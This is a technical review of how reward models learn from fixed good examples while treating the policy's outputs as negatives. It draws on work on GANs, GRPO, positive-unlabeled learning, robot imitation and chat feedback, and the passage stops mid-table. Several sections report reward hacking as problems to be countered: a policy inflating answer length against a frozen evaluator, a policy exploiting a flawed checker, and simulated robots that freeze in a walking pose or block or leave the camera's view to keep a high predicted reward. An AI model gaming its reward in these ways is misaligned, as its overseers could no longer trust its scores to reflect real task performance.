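# Reward models trained on fixed good examples and an optimizer's growing supply of bad ones

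## The setting: fixed good examples and negatives supplied by the optimizer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs during training. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces an output, receives a numerical score for it (the reward), and adjusts so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward exactly, for example by running tests on code. Most tasks have no such program, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) stress in their review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, so developers have to build the reward from data.

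That data can take several forms. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) sort the methods in their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by whether they learn from preferences (people compare two outputs and pick the better one), goals, or demonstrations (examples of an expert doing the task). Demonstrations supply only good examples. A model that has to tell good from bad also needs bad examples, and the easiest source is the system in training, whose outputs all go into the data labeled "bad".

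The negative label on the system's outputs is mostly right early in training, but may no longer be as the system improves. New outputs still get the same label, and the set of good examples stays fixed. Robotics, web search and anomaly detection all have versions of this problem, and much of what researchers know about it comes from those fields.

The evaluator is the scoring model, which the literature also calls a reward model, discriminator, judge, or critic. The policy is the model in training. The positives are the fixed good examples, and mined negatives are policy outputs labeled "bad" in the evaluator's data. A false negative is a mined negative that is in fact good.

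### The training loop

The loop descends from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for producing images. Researchers at Meta, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), give a recent version for language models in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. Without their own addition to it, one pass goes like this:

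1. Take a batch of prompts, each with its positive. In their case the positive is an answer by a stronger model.
2. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy. They sample eight.
3. Pair the policy's answers with the positive for the same prompt, and train the evaluator to score the positive higher.
4. Score the policy's answers with the updated evaluator.
5. Update the policy so that its higher-scoring answers become more likely.
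6. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The positives stay fixed, while the negatives change on every pass because the policy that generates them has changed. In *GLARE* (2026), which applies the loop to forecasting social dynamics, the evaluator receives one positive among several policy outputs and has to give it the top score. In the paper's words, the policy "produces the negatives that define the discriminator's task".

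The evaluator in step 3 can be trained too much or too little. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training it to completion on every pass would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They instead set a fixed number of evaluator updates for each policy update, and in their experiments they used one, which takes the least computation. But according to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single evaluator update per policy update leaves the evaluator lagging behind the policy and makes the reward noisy. That paper's method uses several evaluator updates per pass and clips extreme rewards.

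Most recipes for language models begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to predict each demonstration word by word. This teaches imitation directly but produces nothing that can score a new answer. Fine-tuning also affects how well the loop works afterward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) got worse results when they skipped it. They attribute this to the evaluator too easily telling the demonstrations from the policy's answers at the start.

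Step 5 usually relies on a policy-gradient method: sample outputs, then raise the probability of those that did better than expected and lower the rest. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the average of the group as what to expect. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides how hard the update pushes and in which direction, is

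advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Older methods train a second network, a value model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does not use one, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. In GRPO, adding the same number to every score in a group of answers to the same prompt changes no advantage, so only the differences between those scores matter.

The update also includes a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Training commonly subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model from the reward, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reference model is most often the fine-tuned model that the run started from. The penalty discourages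 the policy from producing strange outputs that happen to score well.

### Reward hacking, and why the evaluator keeps training

When the data are human preferences, the evaluator is conventionally trained once and then frozen. This is simpler than continuing to train it, but it allows reward hacking, in which the policy scores highly by exploiting the evaluator's errors without doing the task well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong optimization. The term isn't limited to learned rewards, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned reward from exploiting visible test cases and from tampering with the test environment.

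*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports an experiment of the learned-reward kind, with an evaluator small enough to inspect in unusual detail. The evaluator is a logistic classifier over eight features of an answer: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, five topic proportions, and length. The positives were 4,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the policy was a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on those same answers. The fitted classifier gave length a positive weight.

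With the evaluator frozen, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC, which is the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random policy answer, fell to 0.076, so the evaluator almost always scored the policy's long answers above the expert ones. When the researchers refitted the evaluator on recent policy answers during the run, length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54, where 0.5 means either answer is equally likely to score higher.

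Answer quality changed in the same way. Another language model compared the fine-tuned policy's answers with the original model's. The policy won 79.0% of the decided comparisons before the loop began, 58.1% after training against the frozen evaluator, and 85.8% after training against the refitted one. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, though, the two schedules had similar win rates, at 83.7% and 84.6%. These results come from one small model and one judge, but they suggest that refitting helps mainly when the evaluator has a weakness to exploit.

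Fresh negatives can also guard against errors in a hand-written reward. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on number puzzles with a deliberately flawed answer checker. When trained on the checker alone, the policy collapsed into exploiting the flaw. When they multiplied the checker's reward by the score of an evaluator that kept learning to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little reward hacking.

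In both experiments, a new exploit soon fills the policy's outputs, those outputs enter the evaluator's data as negatives, and the evaluator learns to mark the exploit down. The evaluator also learns to mark down a new and correct way of doing the task, because the policy's outputs are added as negatives whether or not they are exploits.

### Two losses and one ideal score

The loss, which the evaluator's training minimizes, determines how strong that treatment is. Two losses are most common. In both, s(y) is the score of output y, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, y⁺ is a positive, and y⁻ is a mined negative.

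The logistic loss treats σ(s(y)) as the probability that y is a positive:

logistic loss = −log σ(s(y⁺)) − log(1 − σ(s(y⁻)))

This is the loss of the original adversarial networks, and generative adversarial imitation learning later carried it over to simulated robots.

The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which describes how judges choose between two items. Lambert derives it in a few steps. Give each item a strength e^s. The probability that item i beats item j is its share of the combined strength, e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)), which equals σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). Training then maximizes the log-probability that the positive wins:

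pairwise loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

Suppose now that the evaluator has unlimited data and can represent any function. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the share of output y among the positives and q(y) its share among the mined negatives. Under the logistic loss, output y contributes −p(y) log D − q(y) log(1 − D) on average, where D = σ(s(y)). Setting the derivative to zero gives the result of Goodfellow and colleagues:

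D = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

Converting D back into a score with s = log(D / (1 − D)) gives s(y) = log(p(y) / q(y)). If the data contain k negatives for every positive, k·q(y) replaces q(y), which lowers every output's score by log k.

For the pairwise loss, Ma and colleagues prove the matching result by looking at two outputs a and b at a time. The pair turns up with a as the positive in proportion to p(a)q(b), and with b as the positive in proportion to p(b)q(a). The loss is smallest when σ(s(a) − s(b)) equals the fraction of these cases in which a is the positive. That happens when

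s(a) − s(b) = log(p(a) / q(a)) − log(p(b) / q(b))

One score function satisfies this for every pair at once, so both losses lead to the same place:

s(y) = log(p(y) / q(y)) + c

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the density ratio. GRPO cancels c because c is the same for all answers to a prompt. The choice of loss can still matter in practice. In one comparison by Chi and colleagues, a student model scored 48.9 with their automatic judge when trained with the pairwise loss and 47.9 when trained with the logistic loss.

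An output scores well if it is more common among the positives than among the policy's recent outputs. The formula has no term for quality, so *GLARE* cautions against reading the score as a calibrated measure of quality that holds for any policy.

A policy that succeeds completely produces every output exactly as often as the positives contain it. Then p(y) = q(y), the logarithm is zero, and every output gets the same score, including bad ones. In the terms of Goodfellow and colleagues, the evaluator's probability is ½ everywhere. The signal also fades as the policy approaches this point, a limitation that Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so once the real differences have vanished, it scales the remaining noise up to the size of a normal signal.

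In practice, an evaluator only approximates the ratio, because it has to generalize from a limited number of positives. What it learns depends on which differences are easiest to detect. Damani and colleagues warn that an evaluator given raw text can rely on any statistical difference between human and model writing, such as wordiness or formatting. Such a feature is a source shortcut, meaning that it reveals who produced an output but nothing about how good it is. To limit this risk, they give the evaluator only selected features of an answer, such as a summary of a story instead of its full text. The evaluator can then reward only what those features capture.

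### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. G1 is a good answer that experts usually give, and it makes up 0.89 of the positives. G2 is just as good, but experts rarely give it, so its share is 0.10. B is a bad answer that experts occasionally give by mistake, and its share is 0.01. The scores below are natural logarithms of the density ratio, with c set to zero.

| Output | Share of positives | Share of negatives, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Share of negatives, round 2 | Score, round 2 |
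|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (good, common) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.19 |
| G2 (good, rare) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| B (bad) | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

In round 1 the policy gives the bad answer 80% of the time, and the reward model scores both good answers far above it. In a GRPO group of ten with one G1, one G2 and eight Bs, the advantages are 2.44 for G1, 1.46 for G2 and −0.49 for B. The update therefore makes both good answers more likely and the bad one less likely.

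Suppose G2 is easier for the policy to produce, and its outputs shift to 0.10 G1, 0.80 G2 and 0.10 B. The policy's accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, but its outputs are also the new negatives, so 90% of those are now false negatives. G2's score falls to −2.08 while B's is −2.30, which shrinks the gap between them from 4.38 to 0.22. In a group of ten with one G1, eight G2s and one B, the advantages are 3.00, −0.31 and −0.49, so the update pushes down each G2, a correct answer, nearly two-thirds as hard as it pushes down B.

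If the policy moves a little further, to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, G2 scores −2.20 and B scores −1.61, so the bad answer outranks the good one. This happens whenever the policy gives G2 more than ten times as often as B, because G2 is ten times as common as B among the positives. Keeping older negatives in the data makes these swings smaller.

Whether the low score is an error depends on what the positives are for. If the developer wants the policy to give answers in the same proportions as the experts, the score is correct, because G2 is far too common at 80% and the low score pushes the policy back toward G1. If the positives are only a sample of acceptable answers, and other good answers would do as well, the score is wrong for most of what the policy produces. People who build reward models usually want good answers, but this kind of training loop trains the policy to resemble the positives.

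The example is also harsher than practice in that it treats the three outputs as having nothing in common, so the evaluator can score each separately. A neural network that had learned what makes both G1 and G2 correct could not easily lower the score of one without lowering the other's, but a network that had learned style could do so easily. The arithmetic therefore shows what can go wrong, but finding out how often it does requires measurement.

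This setting raises four questions, each with its own research field. The first is how to label the policy's outputs when an unknown share of them is good. Positive-unlabeled learning deals with this case, in which the learner has some known positives and an unlabeled mixture of good and bad examples. The second is how much an evaluator can learn from the positives alone, which avoids the risk of mislabeling negatives. This is the subject of one-class classification, which developed around detecting faults and intrusions. The third is what happens as the negatives come to resemble the positives. Search engineers seek out such negatives on purpose, a practice called hard-negative mining, and have found that it can do harm when some of them are correct answers. The fourth is how the ratio of the two classes affects training when there are a few hundred positives and the number of negatives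 grows with every pass. In the formula, the ratio only shifts c, but the formula assumes unlimited data. Research on class imbalance studies the effect of the ratio when data is limited.

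## Robot imitation: the learner's successes counted as failures

Robotics researchers encountered false negatives in imitation learning, which trains a policy from recordings of an expert doing a task. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small mistakes lead the robot into situations the expert never visited, where the policy's predictions get worse, so the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward from the recordings, but many of its algorithms repeat reinforcement learning each time they revise the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed that inner loop by alternating between training the policy and training an evaluator, as in adversarial networks.

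In their method, GAIL, the evaluator receives a state (such as the robot's joint positions and speeds) and the action taken in it, and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert. It trains on the logistic loss. A limit on the KL divergence between successive policies keeps a noisy update from moving the policy too far. Ho and Ermon's own formulas label the learner 1 and the expert 0. Most current code reverses these labels, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, so signs differ between papers.

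Ho and Ermon proved that, with the best possible evaluator, this procedure minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's distributions of visits to state-action pairs. The divergence is zero only when the policy visits every pair exactly as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon also pointed out that a finite set of recordings leaves most pairs with a count of zero, so a policy that matched the recordings exactly could never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit. GAIL therefore matches the recordings only approximately, using a neural network that generalizes between recorded states.

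Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid walking task, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never passed 60%. Behavioral cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL only on Reacher, a simple arm task. The evaluators were small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

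### What the evaluator learns once the robot succeeds

Larger evaluators that work from camera images have many more ways to tell the expert from the robot. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe what happens during training. At first the robot fails, and that is mostly how it differs from the expert, so the evaluator's score is a useful reward. Later the robot starts to succeed, but its successes still enter the data as negatives. They differ from the expert's successes only in features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting. The evaluator learns those features and gives the robot a low reward whatever it does.

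Other researchers had treated this as ordinary overfitting, so they limited the evaluator's size, hid some of the information in its input, or randomly distorted the images. Xu and Denil argue that the labels are the deeper problem. If someone marked each robot attempt as a success or a failure, the evaluator could learn that distinction directly, and the robot's successes would serve as extra positive examples. Nobody has those marks during training, but the developer can treat the attempts as unlabeled data instead of assuming they all failed.

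### Learning from positives and unlabeled data

In its basic form, positive-unlabeled (PU) learning assumes that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. Every good example is therefore equally likely to be labeled, whether it is typical or unusual.

In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto derived a correction from this assumption. Call the chance that a good example carries a label c, and train an ordinary classifier g(y) to predict whether example y carries one. A labeled example has to be good and also has to have been picked for labeling, so

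g(y) = c × Pr(y is good), and therefore Pr(y is good) = g(y) / c

If one good example in five has a label, an unlabeled example with g(y) = 0.15 is good with probability 0.75, even though the classifier seems to reject it. One way to estimate c is to average g over labeled good examples that the classifier didn't train on. This works only if each of them is certain to be good, which implies that good and bad examples never look alike. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call that assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*.

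In an imitation loop, the positives and the unlabeled data come from two separate sources, the expert and the policy. The assumption then becomes that the policy's good outputs have the same distribution as the positives. Let η be the class prior, the share of good outputs among everything the policy produces, and let n(y) be the share of output y among the bad ones. With p and q as the shares among the positives and the policy's outputs,

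q(y) = η p(y) + (1 − η) n(y)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that output y is good is η p(y) / q(y), the class prior times the density ratio.

The correction doesn't change how an ideal evaluator ranks outputs, because it multiplies every density ratio by the same number, η. This adds log η to every log-ratio, and a method like GRPO cancels that constant. Any improvement has to come from what a real network learns from limited data, where the choice of loss matters.

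### An unbiased loss that can fall below zero

With true labels, the evaluator's expected loss would be

η × mean over positives of [−log D] + (1 − η) × mean over bad outputs of [−log(1 − D)]

The bad outputs are unknown, but Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama showed in 2014 how to estimate their part of the loss. Averaging −log(1 − D) over both sides of the mixture equation and moving one term across gives

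(1 − η) × mean over bad outputs = mean over policy outputs − η × mean over positives

Substituting this into the first formula gives the PU loss:

η × mean over positives of [−log D] + mean over policy outputs of [−log(1 − D)] − η × mean over positives of [−log(1 − D)]

The middle term penalizes a high score on any policy output, good or bad. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on good outputs, which is estimated from the positives. The estimate of the loss is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true loss over many random samples.

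For the logistic loss, the two terms for positives combine into −η times their average score s, so raising those scores always lowers the loss. A large network can raise them by memorizing the positives. If it could judge outputs only by their quality, it would also have to raise the scores of the policy's good outputs, which would increase the middle term. If η is 0.5 and the network gives every positive a score of 10 and every policy output a score of −10, the estimated loss is about −5, although a true loss can't be negative.

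Kiryo and colleagues showed this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits. The network had about 78,000 adjustable parameters and was trained on 100 positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. Its training loss kept falling and went below zero. On test data, it started out better than a network trained on 100 positives and 50 true negatives, but ended up worse. A linear model trained on the same data didn't have this problem.

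### The non-negative estimator

Their remedy is to stop the estimated loss on bad outputs from going below zero:

η × mean over positives of [−log D] + max{0, mean over policy outputs of [−log(1 − D)] − η × mean over positives of [−log(1 − D)]}

Training computes the part inside the maximum for each small batch of data. If this value is non-negative, the network takes a normal step. If it is negative, the network has fitted that batch too closely and takes a step that raises the value. A small tolerance, β, allows for noise in a single batch. The clipped estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows, provided the true loss on bad examples stays above some positive number.

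They tested the estimator on two image datasets, one text dataset and one numerical dataset, with 1,000 positives each. It removed the overfitting on all four. It beat ordinary training with a limited number of true negatives on the image and numerical datasets and roughly matched it on the text dataset. These experiments replaced the logistic loss with a bounded one, which limits how far below zero the unclipped estimate can go.

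The clip is also how PU learning can discourage reliance on irrelevant features. Suppose the lighting separates every expert image from every robot image. An ordinary evaluator can bring its loss to nearly zero using the lighting alone, and the unclipped PU loss can fall even further. With the clip, scoring all of the robot's images as bad violates the constraint, and training pushes their scores back up. Xu and Denil describe the loss as a regularizer that makes the evaluator label some proportion of the robot's data as positive. They add that which data gets those labels depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

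### From the general loss to PURL

Xu and Denil call their method positive-unlabeled reward learning, or PURL. For imitation, it takes the non-negative estimator and uses expert recordings as positives and the robot's stored attempts as unlabeled data. The evaluator minimizes

η × mean over expert states of [−log D] + max{−β, mean over robot states of [−log(1 − D)] − η × mean over expert states of [−log(1 − D)]}

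The reward for a state is −log(1 − D), where D is the evaluator's output. The evaluator takes only states as input, and the robot's attempts come from the same replay pool as the policy's training data.

The 2019 preprint gives this loss correctly in general notation, but its logistic form contains an error. Inside the maximum it interchanges the averages, subtracting η times the robot's average from the expert's. An evaluator that minimized the interchanged version would tend to score the robot's states high and the expert's low. In the version that Xu and Denil published at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning, the averages are in the right order. That version maximizes

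mean over expert states of [log D] + min{β/η, (1/η) × mean over robot states of [log(1 − D)] − mean over expert states of [log(1 − D)]}

which is the loss above multiplied by −1/η.

### Experiments with a simulated arm

Xu and Denil tried the method on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The evaluators worked from camera images, while the policies received exact positions and forces to make policy learning easier. A policy trained on the true reward served as the expert. They mainly compared the method with a GAIL evaluator that also used heavy image distortion, and ran each method five times per task. The paper plots the returns as curves and doesn't tabulate them.

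| Task | Expert recordings | Class prior, set by hand | GAIL with image distortion | PU version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.25 | Near expert | Near expert |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | Slower, with a lower peak | Near expert |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | Evaluator overfits from 10 million steps | Well above GAIL, below expert |

GAIL without image distortion failed to learn lifting at all. The PU evaluators used the same distortion, so the results show what PU learning adds to regularization, but not that PU learning can replace it.

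Xu and Denil also measured the evaluators' mistakes directly on the lifting task, using expert recordings that neither evaluator had trained on and some known failures. Both evaluators rejected the failures. GAIL's evaluator kept accepting the recordings it had trained on, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the new expert recordings as the robot improved. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the new recordings were successes by the same expert. The PU evaluator accepted all the new recordings throughout.

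Xu and Denil also report that the PU evaluator ended up accepting a share of robot states close to the class prior of 0.5. This doesn't confirm that half of the states were good, because if the assumption holds, the ideal evaluator's average probability over the robot's data equals whatever prior the developer entered.

To make the source of the data easier to detect, they changed the shape of the objects the arm was supposed to ignore, from cubes in the expert recordings to slightly longer blocks in the robot's training. The PU evaluator again led to better policies than GAIL.

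PURL didn't remove the problem entirely. The PU version's performance leveled off and eventually declined on both arm tasks. Xu and Denil suspect that the estimator works less well here than on a static dataset because the data keeps changing.

### Suppressing a reward that the model can't support

The second use of PURL deals with reward hacking. The developer trains a reward model on states with known rewards, but the model can be badly wrong about states unlike those in its data. Xu and Denil add an evaluator, D, that classifies each prediction as reliable or not. Its positives are the states with known rewards, and its unlabeled data are the states that the robot visits. The robot receives the predicted reward if D's output is above 0.5 and zero otherwise.

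Here, a positive is a state where the reward model is reliable, even if the robot is doing badly in it. The data came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to expert performance. It again included 50 recordings each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

Without the extra evaluator, the policies found several exploits:

- In the walking task, the figure held a walking pose without moving.
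- In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

The PU evaluator lowered the reward in each of these cases. The policy trained with it did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward, and reached optimal performance at stacking. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a common defense against reward hacking, worked at first on the walking task, but its results then deteriorated.

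An evaluator that treated all of the robot's states as negatives made the opposite error, eventually rejecting states in which the reward model was right. As a result, performance on lifting and stacking fell after initially improving. The comparison supports PU learning more clearly here than in the imitation tests, because the policy trained with PU learning kept improving on the hardest task.

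### A class prior set by hand

All of these losses require a value for η, which Xu and Denil chose by testing different values. On the lifting task, the evaluator predicted that every attempt was a failure when η was low and a success when it was high. The middle value, 0.5, gave the best policy. Comparing values this way requires measuring how well the resulting policies do the task, which a developer who needs a learned reward may not be able to do.

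The values of η that Xu and Denil chose don't look like estimates of the true share of good states. Every method came close to the expert at walking, so that share should have ended up high, but η was 0.25. Stacking was the task where the imitation policy fell short, yet η was 0.7. They note that the best value depends on the task and the number of recordings, and in practice η seems to set how lenient the evaluator is.

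The true share of successes also rises during training as the policy improves. A replay pool slows the rise by keeping old failures. If the success rate rose steadily from 0% to 100% and the pool kept everything, successes would make up half of the pool at the end. Xu and Denil acknowledge that a fixed η is "not a strictly correct thing to do" and suggest a schedule or a running estimate as future work.

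The effect of a wrong prior is only partly known. Kiryo and colleagues tested priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one. Setting the prior too low did more damage than setting it too high, and on one image dataset the highest value worked best. They suggest that a larger prior makes the clip act more often and so protects better against overfitting. A share of successes that climbs from near zero to near one goes far outside the range they tested.

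The loss on bad outputs also gets harder to estimate as the policy improves. The estimate's error is roughly proportional to η/√(number of positives) + 1/√(number of policy outputs). New policy outputs keep reducing the second term, but the number of positives is fixed, so the first term grows with η. With 100 positives, it rises from 0.01 when η is 0.1 to 0.09 when η is 0.9, while the bad outputs fall from 90% of the data to 10%.

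The share stays constant when the unlabeled data is a fixed log of past attempts. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used PU learning on such a log in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. Their method, ORIL, trains an evaluator on demonstrations and logged attempts, scores the whole log, and then trains a policy from the log without running the robot. For each of four arm tasks, they had 8,000 logged attempts, about a quarter of them successful, and used a small random selection of the successes as demonstrations. They set η to 0.5 for every task.

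The returns on two of the tasks count the time steps, out of 400, that the arm spent with the task solved:

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Evaluator with logged attempts as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Evaluator with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| Evaluator constrained on early frames | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

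The first row shows the result for an evaluator that learns its labels perfectly and therefore rejects every logged success. Switching from ordinary negatives to the PU loss raised the return by 24% on one task and 11% on the other, even though η was about twice the share of successful attempts. The method in the fourth row instead stops the evaluator from telling demonstrations from other attempts by their first ten frames, before the arm has done anything relevant. It did slightly better than the PU loss on the first task and much worse on the second.

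Żołna and colleagues also doubled the size of four other datasets by adding poor attempts. This lowered the true share of good attempts, but they kept the assumed share at 0.5. ORIL's return rose by 10% and 1% on two of the datasets and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The added attempts affect the policy's training as well as the evaluator's, so the fixed assumed share may not have caused the losses.

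More recent methods still set η by hand. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) uses a PU evaluator to score logged data of mixed quality and treats η as a hyperparameter. Yan, Schwing and Wang fixed η at 0.2 in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) and found that their results weren't sensitive to it. In their main dataset, 200,000 of 1.2 million steps came from an expert, so 0.2 was close to the true expert share of one-sixth.

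### PU learning on the three-answer example

The earlier example with two good answers, G1 and G2, and one bad answer, B, shows what happens when the positives aren't a random sample. In the second round, 90% of the policy's answers are good, so suppose that the developer knows this and sets η to 0.9. Multiplying the density ratios by 0.9 gives

| Output | Share of positives | Share of policy outputs | Class prior × density ratio |
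|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (good, common among experts) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| G2 (good, rare among experts) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| B (bad) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last column should contain probabilities, so 8.0 is impossible. If the policy's good answers had the same distribution as the positives, G1 would make up at least 0.9 × 0.89, or 80%, of the policy's output, but it makes up only 10%. The impossible value shows that this assumption is false, but it doesn't correct the estimate for G2. The calculation gives G2, which is a good answer, an 11% chance of being good, hardly more than the bad one.

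Estimating η from the data would make things worse. A standard estimate is the largest value that keeps the implied share of bad outputs from going negative anywhere. Here, G1 limits that value to 0.10/0.89, or about 0.11. A developer using this estimate would conclude that 11% of the policy's answers are good, when the true figure is 90%.

The non-negative loss doesn't separate G2 from B either. With η at 0.9, G1's share among the positives is so large that the term inside the maximum can stay below zero even if the evaluator also scores G2 and B very highly. The loss can then approach zero while the evaluator rates all three answers as almost certainly good. This resembles the lifting experiment, in which a high η made the evaluator predict success for every attempt.

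PU learning makes it easier to train a network that recognizes what G1 and G2 have in common, because it no longer forces the network to reject all of the policy's answers. It works best when the policy succeeds in the same ways as the expert, which is plausible for lifting a banana but less so for tasks with many solutions. User clicks and ratings have a related problem, because people don't choose at random which good answers to label.

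### Scoring the demonstrations, and other changes

*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), short for positive-negative GAIL, addresses mistakes among the positives. It assumes that some demonstrations are poor and that a fifth of all demonstrations come with a confidence score r, the probability that the demonstration is optimal. A classifier predicts r for the rest. Each demonstration then counts as a positive with weight r and as a negative with weight 1 − r. The policy's outputs still count entirely as negatives, which is the labeling that Xu and Denil objected to.

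For the ideal evaluator, the reward for output y is

log[(p(y) + q(y)) / ((1 − r) p(y) + q(y))]

If r is 1, this is the ordinary GAIL reward. If r is 0, the reward is zero, however common the output is among the demonstrations. Suppose the confidence scores are correct, so G1 and G2 have r = 1 and B has r = 0. With the second-round shares, the ordinary rewards for G2 and B are 0.12 and 0.10, and PN-GAIL lowers B's to zero. When the policy shifts to 5% G1, 90% G2 and 5% B, ordinary GAIL gives B a higher reward (0.18) than G2 (0.11). PN-GAIL still gives B zero, so G2 has the higher reward.

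But G2's own reward remains small, and it shrinks further as the policy uses G2 more often. A good answer that appears in no demonstration gets zero reward, the same as a bad one.

Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, and it had the highest returns on all of them. The difference was clearest on a pendulum task where a mediocre policy had supplied four-fifths of the demonstrations. There, PN-GAIL came close to the optimal policy while the other methods failed. The confidence scores for that task came from the simulator's own rewards, which are more reliable than human ratings would be. However, the method still worked reasonably well after the researchers added noise to the scores. It also needed few scores, since cutting the share of demonstrations with scores from 20% to 1% reduced performance only slightly on a task with a simulated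 four-legged robot.

Another approach is to find outputs that can safely be labeled bad. Yan and colleagues train a PU evaluator, take the 80% of logged trajectories with the lowest average scores as negatives, and train a second evaluator on those. This suits their data, which consists mostly of random movement. With the second-round answers in the example, the lowest 80% would include all of B and most of G2, so seven-eighths of the supposedly safe negatives would be correct answers. As printed, their loss also has a maximum where its signs call for a minimum, so the unlabeled data would drop out of the loss whenever training was going normally.

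Unlabeled data has the practical advantage that it doesn't become wrong with age. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) applies this to safety constraints. The demonstrations show allowed states, and the policy's high-reward trajectories are unlabeled because they may include forbidden states. Attempts from earlier rounds can stay in the data because they were never labeled as bad. *UNIQ* (2024) includes a comparison method that reverses the roles, with known bad demonstrations as the labeled class and everything else as unlabeled.

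*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) extends the non-negative estimator to cases where the two classes differ greatly in size and the good examples in the unlabeled data are hard to tell from bad ones. A version of this problem arises in reward modeling, because as a policy improves, its remaining failures become the smaller class and may look more and more like successes. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) repeats an older criticism of adversarial imitation, that such methods often copy the teacher so closely that the robot follows a path that doesn't suit its current situation.

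## Chat feedback: reward models trained on clicks and silence

Chatbot users rarely rate answers, but they copy some and leave a heart or a thumbs-up on a few. These reactions are much cheaper to collect than ratings from paid annotators. They also give positive-unlabeled data, in which the answers that drew no reaction are unlabeled. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training an evaluator on such data.

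They name two problems. The data contains no definite negatives, since a satisfied user may read an answer and leave. Some good answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction, so the labeled answers aren't a random sample of the good ones. An earlier draft, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference*, illustrates both with four chats. A user who asks for the planets in order copies a correct list, but not a list that omits Earth. A user who feels overwhelmed at work closes the chat whether the answer is a helpful breathing exercise or advice to work harder. The log contains one copy and three silences, one of them after a good answer.

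### Propensity

Standard PU learning uses one constant, c, for the chance that a good example gets a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let this chance depend on the example's features and call it the propensity. For a chat answer,

chance of a copy = chance that the answer is good × propensity

Suppose many users ask how to tell a manager that they have too much work. The chatbot gives half of them a draft message and the other half general advice. Users copy half of the good drafts, because they need the text, but only a tenth of the good advice, which they mostly just read.

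| | Draft message | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
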